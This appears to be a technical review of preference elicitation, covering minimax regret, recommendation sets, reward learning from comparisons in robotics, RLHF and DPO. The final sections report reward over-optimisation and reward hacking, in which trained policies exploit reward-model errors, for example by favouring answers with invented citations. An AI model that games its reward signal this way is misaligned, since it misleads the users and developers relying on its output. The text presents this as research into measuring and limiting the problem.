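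Minimax regret also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and can reverse a ranking in much the same way as the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Suppose a new flat appears that appeals to people who dislike B, with a utility of 0.8 × (1 − B's utility). If B has a utility of 0 for the tenant, the new flat has a utility of 0.8, so the maximum regret of choosing B rises to 0.8. The maximum regret is still 0.6 for A, and is 1 for the new flat. The site therefore recommends A instead of B after the new flat is added, even though it doesn't recommend the new flat.

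One compromise is to use probabilities to choose the questions and worst cases to make the decision. Wang and Boutilier tried this in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, after finding that worst-case reasoning can be a bad way to choose questions. For example, a site might have to recommend one of three flats, each of which could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the tenant. Whichever flat it recommends, she could lose 1. If it asks about one flat and she gives a discouraging answer, the other two are as uncertain as before, and she could still lose 1. The same is true whichever flat it asks about, so a site that judges questions by their worst answer has no reason to ask any.

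In simulated auctions for three goods, this rule never got beyond five questions, and the maximum possible loss still averaged 0.8. Wang and Boutilier then chose questions by their expected reduction in maximum regret. Within 20 questions, the maximum possible loss fell below 0.1, and the actual loss was close to zero. In a test on booking flights, they compared a prior that roughly matched the simulated travellers with one that treated all utilities as equally likely. The better prior helped, but the cruder one also reduced the loss very quickly. The guaranteed limit on the loss holds even when the prior is wrong, although the interview can take longer.

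A mistaken answer can make the system underestimate the user's possible loss. Suppose flat B is worth 0.8 to the tenant, but she clicks "no" when the site asks if it is worth at least 0.4. A system that treats answers as hard constraints permanently rules out the true value. It recommends A and reports a maximum loss of zero, although she has lost 0.4. Boutilier and colleagues designed their questions so that no answer can contradict an earlier one. This lets the calculation continue, but it also means that no contradiction can expose the mistake.

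A Bayesian system that allows for 10% errors would lower the probability that B is worth at least 0.4 from 60% to 14%. If it asked again and she said "yes", the probability would return to 60%, provided her errors are independent. People misread and misclick, so this ability to recover from a wrong answer is a strong reason to prefer the Bayesian method, even with a rough prior.

### Showing several options at once

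Shopping sites usually show several products together, which lets them recommend products and ask about preferences at the same time. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under fairly general conditions the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. The two aims can seem to conflict, because a good recommendation relies on existing information about the shopper, while a good question is meant to gather more. FlatFinder kept them apart by showing three matches and three suggestions.

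Suppose half of all tenants care mostly about the walk to work and half about space, and the site has three flats:

| Flat | Utility if she cares about the walk | Utility if she cares about space |
|---|---|---|
| Near and small | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Far and large | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The middling flat is the best single recommendation. But if the site can show two flats and let the tenant take her favourite, it should show the near and far ones, which give every tenant a utility of 0.9. The near and middling flats give an average of only 0.75. A site that lists the options with the highest expected utilities would choose the wrong pair.

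The two pairs are equally good questions. Either choice shows what the tenant cares about, and the site can then find her a flat worth 0.9. The near and far flats are therefore the best pair for both purposes.

The general proof depends on replacing each option in any question with what the site would recommend if the person chose that option. If the question offers the near and middling flats, the near flat stays and the far flat replaces the middling one, because only tenants who care about space would have chosen the middling flat.

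If the site offers the new set as a recommendation, the person can take whatever the site would have given her after the original question, or something she likes better. Recommending the new set is therefore worth at least as much as asking the original question, so no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set. Using that best set as a question is also worth at least as much as recommending it, because the site can then give her what she chose. Viappiani and Boutilier proved a matching result for minimax regret.

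The result holds exactly if people always choose their favourite. It also holds if they choose each of the other options with the same small probability, as long as the site may show fewer options than the maximum. Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer menus, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. In that model, people often make mistakes when two options are nearly equal, but those mistakes lose little utility, and mistakes that lose a lot are rare. If γ is the number by which the model multiplies differences in utility, the average loss from errors in choosing between two options is at most about 0.28/γ. The loss is greatest when the options differ by 1.28/γ, and the person then picks the worse one 22% of the time.

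A site can therefore ask good questions using the flats it actually has, rather than inventing them as researchers do in conjoint analysis. The customer can stop whenever she likes one of them. Searching for the best recommendation set instead of the best question also saves computing time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, for a catalogue of 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while finding the best recommendation set took two days. Repeating the replacement step until nothing changed took 0.05 seconds. This shortcut doesn't always find the best set, but in most simulations the system found the customer's best product after a few questions.

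The theorem covers only the value of the next question, so a sequence chosen one question at a time can still miss what several questions would achieve together. It also assumes that the tenant's utilities are fixed before she sees the flats. The FlatFinder suggestions were meant to remind students of preferences they hadn't yet stated, and this model assigns no value to such reminders.

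## Questions about behaviour, 2009–2020

A tenant can judge a flat as a whole, but a cleaning robot makes thousands of small decisions in an afternoon, and each one affects what it can do next. Planning the robot's behaviour requires a reward for every action in every state. From 2009 onwards, AI researchers treated these rewards as unknown utilities and used regret and information gain to decide which questions to ask. Most preferred asking people to compare stretches of behaviour to asking about single steps.

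### Asking about one step at a time

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier 2012, first presented in 2009) gives three reasons why people struggle to specify a reward function. Few people can put exact numbers on how much they like or dislike something. A reward function requires such a number for every state and action. People may also confuse the reward for a step with the value of what that step makes possible.

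Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound for each reward. It then asks bound queries, such as whether the reward for driving close to the vase is at least −0.5. It can pose the question as a standard gamble, in which the tenant chooses between having the robot drive close to the vase once and a lottery over the best and worst things the robot could do in a single step.

The system calculates a policy's value by multiplying each reward by how often the policy would collect it, with later steps counting for less, and adding up the results. It then applies minimax regret to policies instead of flats, and recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

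For example, a short route past the vase might pick up 30 crumbs and pass the vase ten times, while a longer route picks up 24 crumbs and avoids it. Each crumb is worth 1, and the reward for passing the vase is somewhere between −1 and 0. The short route is worth between 20 and 30, and the long route is worth 24. The tenant could lose up to 4 if the robot takes the short route and up to 6 if it takes the long one, so a robot that must choose without asking should take the short route. If it first asks whether a pass is worth at least −0.5 and she says yes, the short route is certainly better. If she says no, the robot should switch to the long route, and the most she could lose falls to 1.

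Regan and Boutilier adapted two rules for choosing questions from the earlier work on products. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. If the reward for driving to the edge of the stairs is between −100 and −50, this means asking about the stairs before the vase, although no sensible policy goes near the stairs. The second is to multiply the width of each range by how often the robot would collect that reward, under either the recommended policy or the rival that could beat it by the most, and to ask about the reward with the highest result. The stairs score 50 × 0 = 0 and the vase scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the question is about the vase.

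They compared the rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. A computer answered the questions without errors, using a hidden reward function. With the second rule, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It asked up to eight questions about a few important rewards and none about most of the others. At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. The widest-range rule left only 15.6%, but it reduced regret more slowly.

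A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and a real server would have to run intensive simulations to answer a question about any of them. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When the system instead chose policies by their worst possible value, its questions covered 68%. Calculating regret exactly was feasible only for small problems, so Regan and Boutilier approximated it here, which took under three seconds each time.

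Because a computer gave the answers, these experiments avoided confusion between reward and value. A real tenant might assign a high reward to driving through the kitchen doorway because the kitchen is full of crumbs. The robot would then count the crumbs twice, and might drive back and forth through the doorway to collect the reward again. Regan and Boutilier left this problem open but suggested other queries that might help. People could compare whole policies, which is demanding, or trajectories, which may contain irrelevant detail. They could also compare summaries, such as the number of crumbs collected and vases broken.

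### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning were also starting to use comparisons. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag proposed having a robot demonstrate policies for an expert to rank. That year, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the trajectories that followed different actions, and used the results to learn a ranking of the actions in each state. Neither method requires anyone to specify numerically how much one outcome is worth relative to another.

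*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a program that showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state. The program had to use as few queries as possible to work out which policy the expert had in mind. It learned effective policies on four benchmark problems.

The main alternative was to learn from demonstrations. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also called this preference elicitation, and derived a probability distribution over a person's preferences from observed behaviour. But Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that a robot arm with many joints is hard to use for demonstrations. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*,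 cite earlier work in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did, but preferred a more defensive one.

Bıyık (2022) explains the drawback of comparisons in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. A comparison supplies only one choice, while a demonstration shows what the person does at every step. That choice carries at most one bit of information, so it matters which trajectories the robot shows.

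Robotics researchers usually assumed that the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of a few features φ, as market researchers do for products:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ).

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model. If ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference in features between two trajectories, then

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·ψ)).

Suppose the cleaning robot's features are dust collected and noise made. On afternoon A it collects 5 units of dust and makes 4 units of noise, and on afternoon B it collects 3 and makes 1, so ψ = (2, 3). The robot considers three sets of weights equally likely, and the tenant chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that a person with those weights would choose A, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

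| Weights on dust and noise | w · ψ | Chance of choosing A | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.6, −0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3, −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The average weight on dust rises from 0.6 to 0.73. In practice the weights can take any value, so the computer represents the distribution with a large random sample. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used 1,000 sets of weights.

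### Choosing the next pair

Sadigh and colleagues had the robot construct the trajectories as well as choose between them. In their driving simulator, the program could design two manoeuvres for the same stretch of road, with other cars moving around it. It selected the pair by volume removal. Before rescaling, an answer shrinks the total probability of all the sets of weights, and the program looks for the pair that guarantees the largest reduction. It maximises the smaller of

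E[1 − P(A over B | w)] and E[1 − P(B over A | w)],

where E is the average over the current distribution of w. In the cleaning example, either answer removes half of the total, which is the most this rule can guarantee. In simulations, the program found the right weights faster with this method than when it didn't choose its queries actively or didn't construct the trajectories itself.

Designing each pair separately makes the person wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests on five simulated tasks, it took 79 to 189 seconds per query. They reduced this to 4 to 6 seconds by preparing ten queries at once from a pool of 500,000 random pairs. The ten most informative pairs are often nearly identical, so their best method started with the top 200. It repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and discarded the less informative one, until ten were left. The robot can't use an answer until the next batch,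 so this approach generally needs more queries.

They also had ten people answer 150 queries about driving and about tossing a ball into one of two baskets. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing. Most people wanted much the same driving style, although one preferred a collision to leaving the road. Preferences about tossing varied more. Among those who wanted the ball in the green basket, some would accept the red one as second best, while others preferred a long throw that missed both, because it at least looked like an attempt at the green one. The method could detect such differences, but the study didn't compare it with any other.

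In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a serious flaw in volume removal. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks each copy half the time whatever her weights are. Either answer therefore removes half of the total, so this useless question gets the highest possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the computer usually settled on another pair before finding this one. Even then, it tended to choose pairs that people could hardly tell apart, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

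Bıyık and colleagues used information gain instead, which they wrote as

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is how uncertain she herself would be, averaged over the weights she might have. A good question is hard for the robot to predict but easy for her to answer. For the cleaning example, the two rules give these scores:

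| Pair of afternoons | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical ones | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.21 bits |
| Two that differ twice as much as A and B | 0.5 | 0.48 bits |

The researchers tested this with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot that reached for an object among obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features to make their answers more consistent, so ordinary users might answer less reliably.

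The robot can also subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it only needs to look one question ahead to decide when to stop, because several questions together never yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. The expected value of information doesn't have this property. In Boutilier's six-district example, the first question yields 0.92 bits but has no value by itself. But a designer who uses information gain has to decide how many bits a minute of the tenant's time is worth.

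### Asking for a reason

A choice between trajectories, like a choice between flats, doesn't reveal the person's reason. Basu and colleagues therefore added a feature query, in which the person says which feature was most responsible for their preference. The answer provides some of the information a shopper gives by clicking "closer" or "cheaper".

They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. The probability of naming feature f is proportional to

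exp(β · w_f · |difference in feature f|),

where w_f is the importance of the feature and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The robot uses this answer to update its distribution over the weights, just as it uses the choice itself.

In the user study, ten students with driving experience answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature query added. The computer learned a reward function from each set, and the students then compared the resulting driving in ten new situations. They chose the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. Each comparison with a feature query asked two questions instead of one, so the study doesn't show which method is more effective per minute of answering. But the students didn't seem to mind the extra work, and most felt naming a feature helped them compare the trajectories.

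A pilot study supported that impression. The estimated β for the comparisons themselves was 5.65 when people also named a feature and 1.6 when they didn't. If one trajectory is better by 0.5, the person would pick it 94% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. Part of the improvement may come from how the program chose trajectories, because it favoured pairs that differed in only a few features.

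Letting people skip the feature query when they were unsure also improved learning in simulations. Surprisingly, the results got much worse when the program accounted for possible skips when choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal caused this. Their method also needs features that people can understand, such as speed or distance from other cars.

### Asking at the right moment

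People find it easier to judge a situation they are in than one described in writing. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, note that home buyers visit an average of ten homes, and that 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside. Perrault and Boutilier therefore assume that how much effort an answer takes and how accurate it is depend on how close the question is to what the person has recently experienced.

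Their example is a heating system that responds to changing electricity prices. It might ask how much money the user would need to save to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. She can answer more easily if she is sitting in the room at about that temperature. The system might therefore change the temperature partly to ask a better question, so, unlike Regan and Boutilier's system, it can't finish the interview before it starts to act.

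They simulated users with weather and heating data from Austin, Texas, for 1,000 hours. This table shows the average benefit to the user in dollars, minus the cost of answering questions:

| Strategy | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Leave the heating and cooling off | $514 |
| Ask a question every hour | $664 |
| Ask every hour, up to 200 questions | $861 |
| Ask only when the answer is worth more than its cost | $892 |
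| Know the user's preferences from the start | $1,248 |

With the selective strategy, the system asked roughly 180 questions, at a total cost of $58, compared with $348 for asking every hour. The strategy's advantage over the one with a limit of 200 questions was larger when later benefits counted for less, because the system didn't ask most of its questions at the beginning. In a longer simulation of the selective strategy, the system asked more questions when winter changed to summer, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned the user's winter preferences.

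The experiment used simulated users, who followed a formula that made familiar situations easier to judge. It therefore shows how a system could exploit this effect, but not how large the effect is in real people.

### Reward and what comes next

Comparing short clips of behaviour can again confuse reward with long-term value. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charging dock, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the dock, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip total −2, so a model that adds up the rewards predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Most people would surely prefer the first, because the robot ends closer to the dock.

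Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much worse the robot did than it could have done. If each action has a predictable effect, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the robot could still collect from that point. For the clip towards the dock, this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. For the other it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with regret in place of summed reward, 98% will prefer the first clip.

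*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar pair of clips and examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning program assumes that they add up rewards. In the dock example, the program would score a step towards the dock 2 points higher than a step away from it, although both have the same true reward. A robot that always takes the step with the highest score would still reach the dock. But if the tenant moves the dock, those scores would send the robot to the old location, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would still lead it to the new one by the shortest route.

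The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state, continue until the task ends, and involve no chance events. Showing people complete attempts can therefore avoid the problem, but these attempts take longer to watch.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model fitted people's choices better and produced reward functions that matched their wishes more closely. They left tests with deep neural networks to later work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that many researchers still add up rewards because doing so is simpler. Under the regret model, the program has to work out the best possible future for each reward function it considers, and again whenever its estimate changes. Knox and colleagues also suggested changing the interface to encourage people to answer in the way the model assumes.

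### Different rewards, same behaviour

A robot may not need to know the exact reward function. If the tenant doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves the best policy unchanged for a heating system that runs indefinitely, which is why Perrault and Boutilier could ask only about differences. But the constant can matter a great deal when a task has an end. If the robot gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it will avoid the dock for as long as it can. Under the summed-reward model, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this mistake, because the constant adds the same amount to both.

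When two reward functions do lead to the same behaviour, a question that distinguishes them is a waste of time. Information gain ignores this. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. It might measure whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then chooses the query Q with the highest value of

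Σ P(a | Q) · E[f(w, w′) | a], summed over the answers a.

Here w and w′ are two independent draws from the distribution the robot would have after answer a. The score is high if the reward functions that remain plausible would mostly lead to the same behaviour.

For example, three reward functions might be equally likely, with the first two making the robot clean in the same way. Let f be 1 for two functions that produce the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. One question separates the first function from the other two, and another separates the third from the first two. Both questions yield 0.92 bits if the tenant answers without error, but the second question scores 1 because it settles how the robot should clean, while the first scores only 2/3. Information gain is a special case of this method in which f depends on the probability of the weights instead of on behaviour.

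Ellis and colleagues tested the method on problems that required learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In another, the program learned to judge writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, and the researchers tested it on comments about philosophy. The new method learned rewards that transferred up to 85% better than those from information gain. In the writing test, a version whose f aimed to predict people's answers eventually ranked comments better than the version whose f was designed for ranking.

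A computer simulated all the answers, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. The method also relies on a probability distribution over the weights, which is hard to maintain for a neural network with millions of weights. Ellis and colleagues left that case to future work, although Christiano and colleagues had been training neural networks on comparisons since 2017.

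## Comparisons for deep learning and language models, 2017–2026

The robots in the studies by Sadigh, Bıyık and their colleagues scored behaviour on a few features that a programmer had chosen. The features of a good backflip or a good summary are much harder to list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues kept the comparison queries and the Bradley–Terry model but replaced the list of features with a neural network that learned a reward directly from what the agent observed and did. In 2022, OpenAI used the same approach to turn a language model into an assistant.

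### Learning a reward from short clips

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
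3. Another training process adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.

As the network improves, the agent behaves differently, which produces new clips to compare.

The network gives a reward to every step, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip. It then applies the Bradley–Terry model with one change, an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))) + 0.05.

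Suppose the network scores clip A 10 points above clip B, and the person picks B. The plain model gives that answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, so training would change the network considerably to fit it. With the 10% assumption, the probability is about 5% because the answer may be a slip, and training would change the network much less.

Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer a query. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, and the results varied more. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function. This took 900 answers and less than an hour of their own time.

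In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained on the game's own score. An agent rarely learns to overtake by trying random actions, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. They were apparently judging what a clip would lead to, as Knox and colleagues later proposed, and here this helped the agent learn.

### Which clips to show

The program trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and used them to choose its questions. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions differed most. A pair was a good candidate if the networks predicted a 90%, 80% and 20% chance that a person would prefer clip A, and a poor one if all three predicted 50%.

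Christiano and colleagues called choosing queries by disagreement a crude approximation and wrote that the expected value of information would be a better basis. They trained agents on simulated answers with and without this method, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing queries at random.

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. If the program collected them all at the beginning, the reward network learned only about the agent's early, clumsy behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Comparing single frames instead of clips also worked badly on the robotics tasks.

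The researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of questions further. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, and the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

### From clips to written answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their ability to spot harmful text. They trained GPT-3 to imitate sample answers written by the contractors, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of the model's answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to score well on the reward model.

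For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons and is much faster than collecting each one separately. But comparisons from the same prompt are closely related, and shuffling all the comparisons together made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together solved the problem.

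The reinforcement-learning stage also included a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the model received

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π_ref is the probability before this stage began. If β is 0.1 and the answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.23. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

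The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. However, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and some of the disagreement may have come from individual contractors' answers varying from day to day.

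Systems are commonly trained on demonstrations, such as sample answers, and then on comparisons. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) warn that a system trained in this order may forget what it learned only from the demonstrations. Their alternative turns each demonstration into comparisons by assuming that the teacher prefers it to anything the agent does. In tests with simulated feedback, combining several kinds often worked better than relying on one.

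### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. With the KL penalty, the best policy for any reward function r is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

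r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, as the reward model's arbitrary zero point did. Training can therefore adjust the language model directly to minimise, over all the comparisons,

−log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]),

where σ is the logistic function. People answer the same questions as before, and DPO makes the same assumptions about how they choose.

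The formula for the best policy also shows how training can exaggerate a preference. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and the original model gives the two answers equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, even though people chose it 27% of the time.

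### Human comparisons in 2026

The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) divides the later training of language models into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to requests. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The textbook describes human preference data as hard to replace.

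Many tasks have no single correct answer to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer approach to such tasks, in which an AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The criteria for a tenant's letter of complaint might be that it names the fault, sets a deadline and stays polite. If the program adds up the scores, the rubric works like Keeney and Raiffa's additive value function and needs the same independence condition. That condition fails for a reader who enjoys a joke in a correct answer but resents one in a wrong answer.

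AI systems can also write the rubrics from human comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each pair that a person has judged, and checks whether each rubric supports the person's choice. *C2* (2026) trains a rubric writer and an AI judge on such choices. Because some rubrics are misleading, the judge learns to assess a rubric before following it. Basu and colleagues had asked people for the reason behind each choice, whereas these systems try to infer it. A developer can still read and correct the inferred criteria, as a renter could with her profile in Apt Decision.

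Some projects use people mainly as a final check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks written in code. Several AI judges and three human annotators then compared the resulting answers.

### Two traditions of asking

The same type of question now serves two quite different purposes:

| | Elicitation for a decision | Reward learning from comparisons |
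|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Usually the person the decision is for | Usually contractors or AI judges, on behalf of users |
| How many questions | Up to 16 in the prenatal study, about 160 in the simulated car search | 700 for a simulated robot, 5,500 for an Atari game, rankings for 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT |
| What designers assume about preferences | Fixed utilities, often a sum over known attributes | One reward function for everyone, with random errors in the answers |
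| How the system chooses queries | By their expected value or their effect on regret | Often at random from the model's recent behaviour |
| When asking stops | When further questions aren't worth their cost, or the possible loss is small enough | Usually when the labelling budget runs out |
| What the answers are for | Choosing an option from a list | Training a policy that produces new behaviour |

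The lack of a stopping rule may partly reflect habit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that reinforcement-learning researchers are used to generating as much data as they want from simulators, so they worry more about computing time than about whether the data can identify the right answer.

The last row of the table matters most. The letting site could choose among flats A, B and C without learning more about C, because C could not be the best. A language model does not choose from a fixed list of answers, and if the reward model overrates a kind of answer that nobody has compared, training will tend to push the language model towards it.

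Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores almost all of them correctly. But one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive invented citation. Such an answer is really worth −3, and the reward model gives it 10. If people have judged 500 answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them contained an invented citation. A developer now uses best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score:

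| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has an invented citation | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers rises and then collapses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that this depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. If the reward model overrated every answer by 10 points, the program would still choose the best one.

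### Measuring over-optimisation

People can't judge millions of answers, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. It answered the comparison queries, a second reward model learned from its answers, and the researchers then optimised against the second model while tracking the gold-standard score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in that score followed the formula

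R = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants. If a = 2 and b = 1, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and is back to zero at d = 7.4. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold-standard score at any given distance.

DPO has the same problem, although it trains no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

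More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. Even if a program could identify the best of those answers, its average gain would be at most about σ√(2 log 2M). A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K). The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

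√min(log M, K).

Developers should let the model move further from the original only as fast as log M grows. With too few comparisons, extra optimisation will mostly exploit errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters answer between 600 and 300,000 comparison queries. They trained much smaller reward models on the answers and measured the best gain each could achieve. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. In the simplest version of the law, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory assumes that earlier answers don't affect which questions are asked later,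 and the experiment involved no human judges.

Christiano and colleagues' remedy of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also works for language models, up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round of retraining the reward model on new feedback, but later rounds brought smaller improvements. Starting each round from the original language model was most reliable, because models that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

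A reward model that predicts comparisons more accurately isn't necessarily safer to optimise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses during policy training. Training steers the policy towards unusual answers with high scores, unlike the ordinary answers in the validation tests.

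### Does choosing the questions still help?

In the robot studies, the system learned more from well-chosen questions than from random ones. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure for language models. The model writes pairs of answers to a large batch of prompts, a formula ranks the pairs by how useful it would be to label them, and a judge labels only the top ones. The program then fine-tunes the model and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out.

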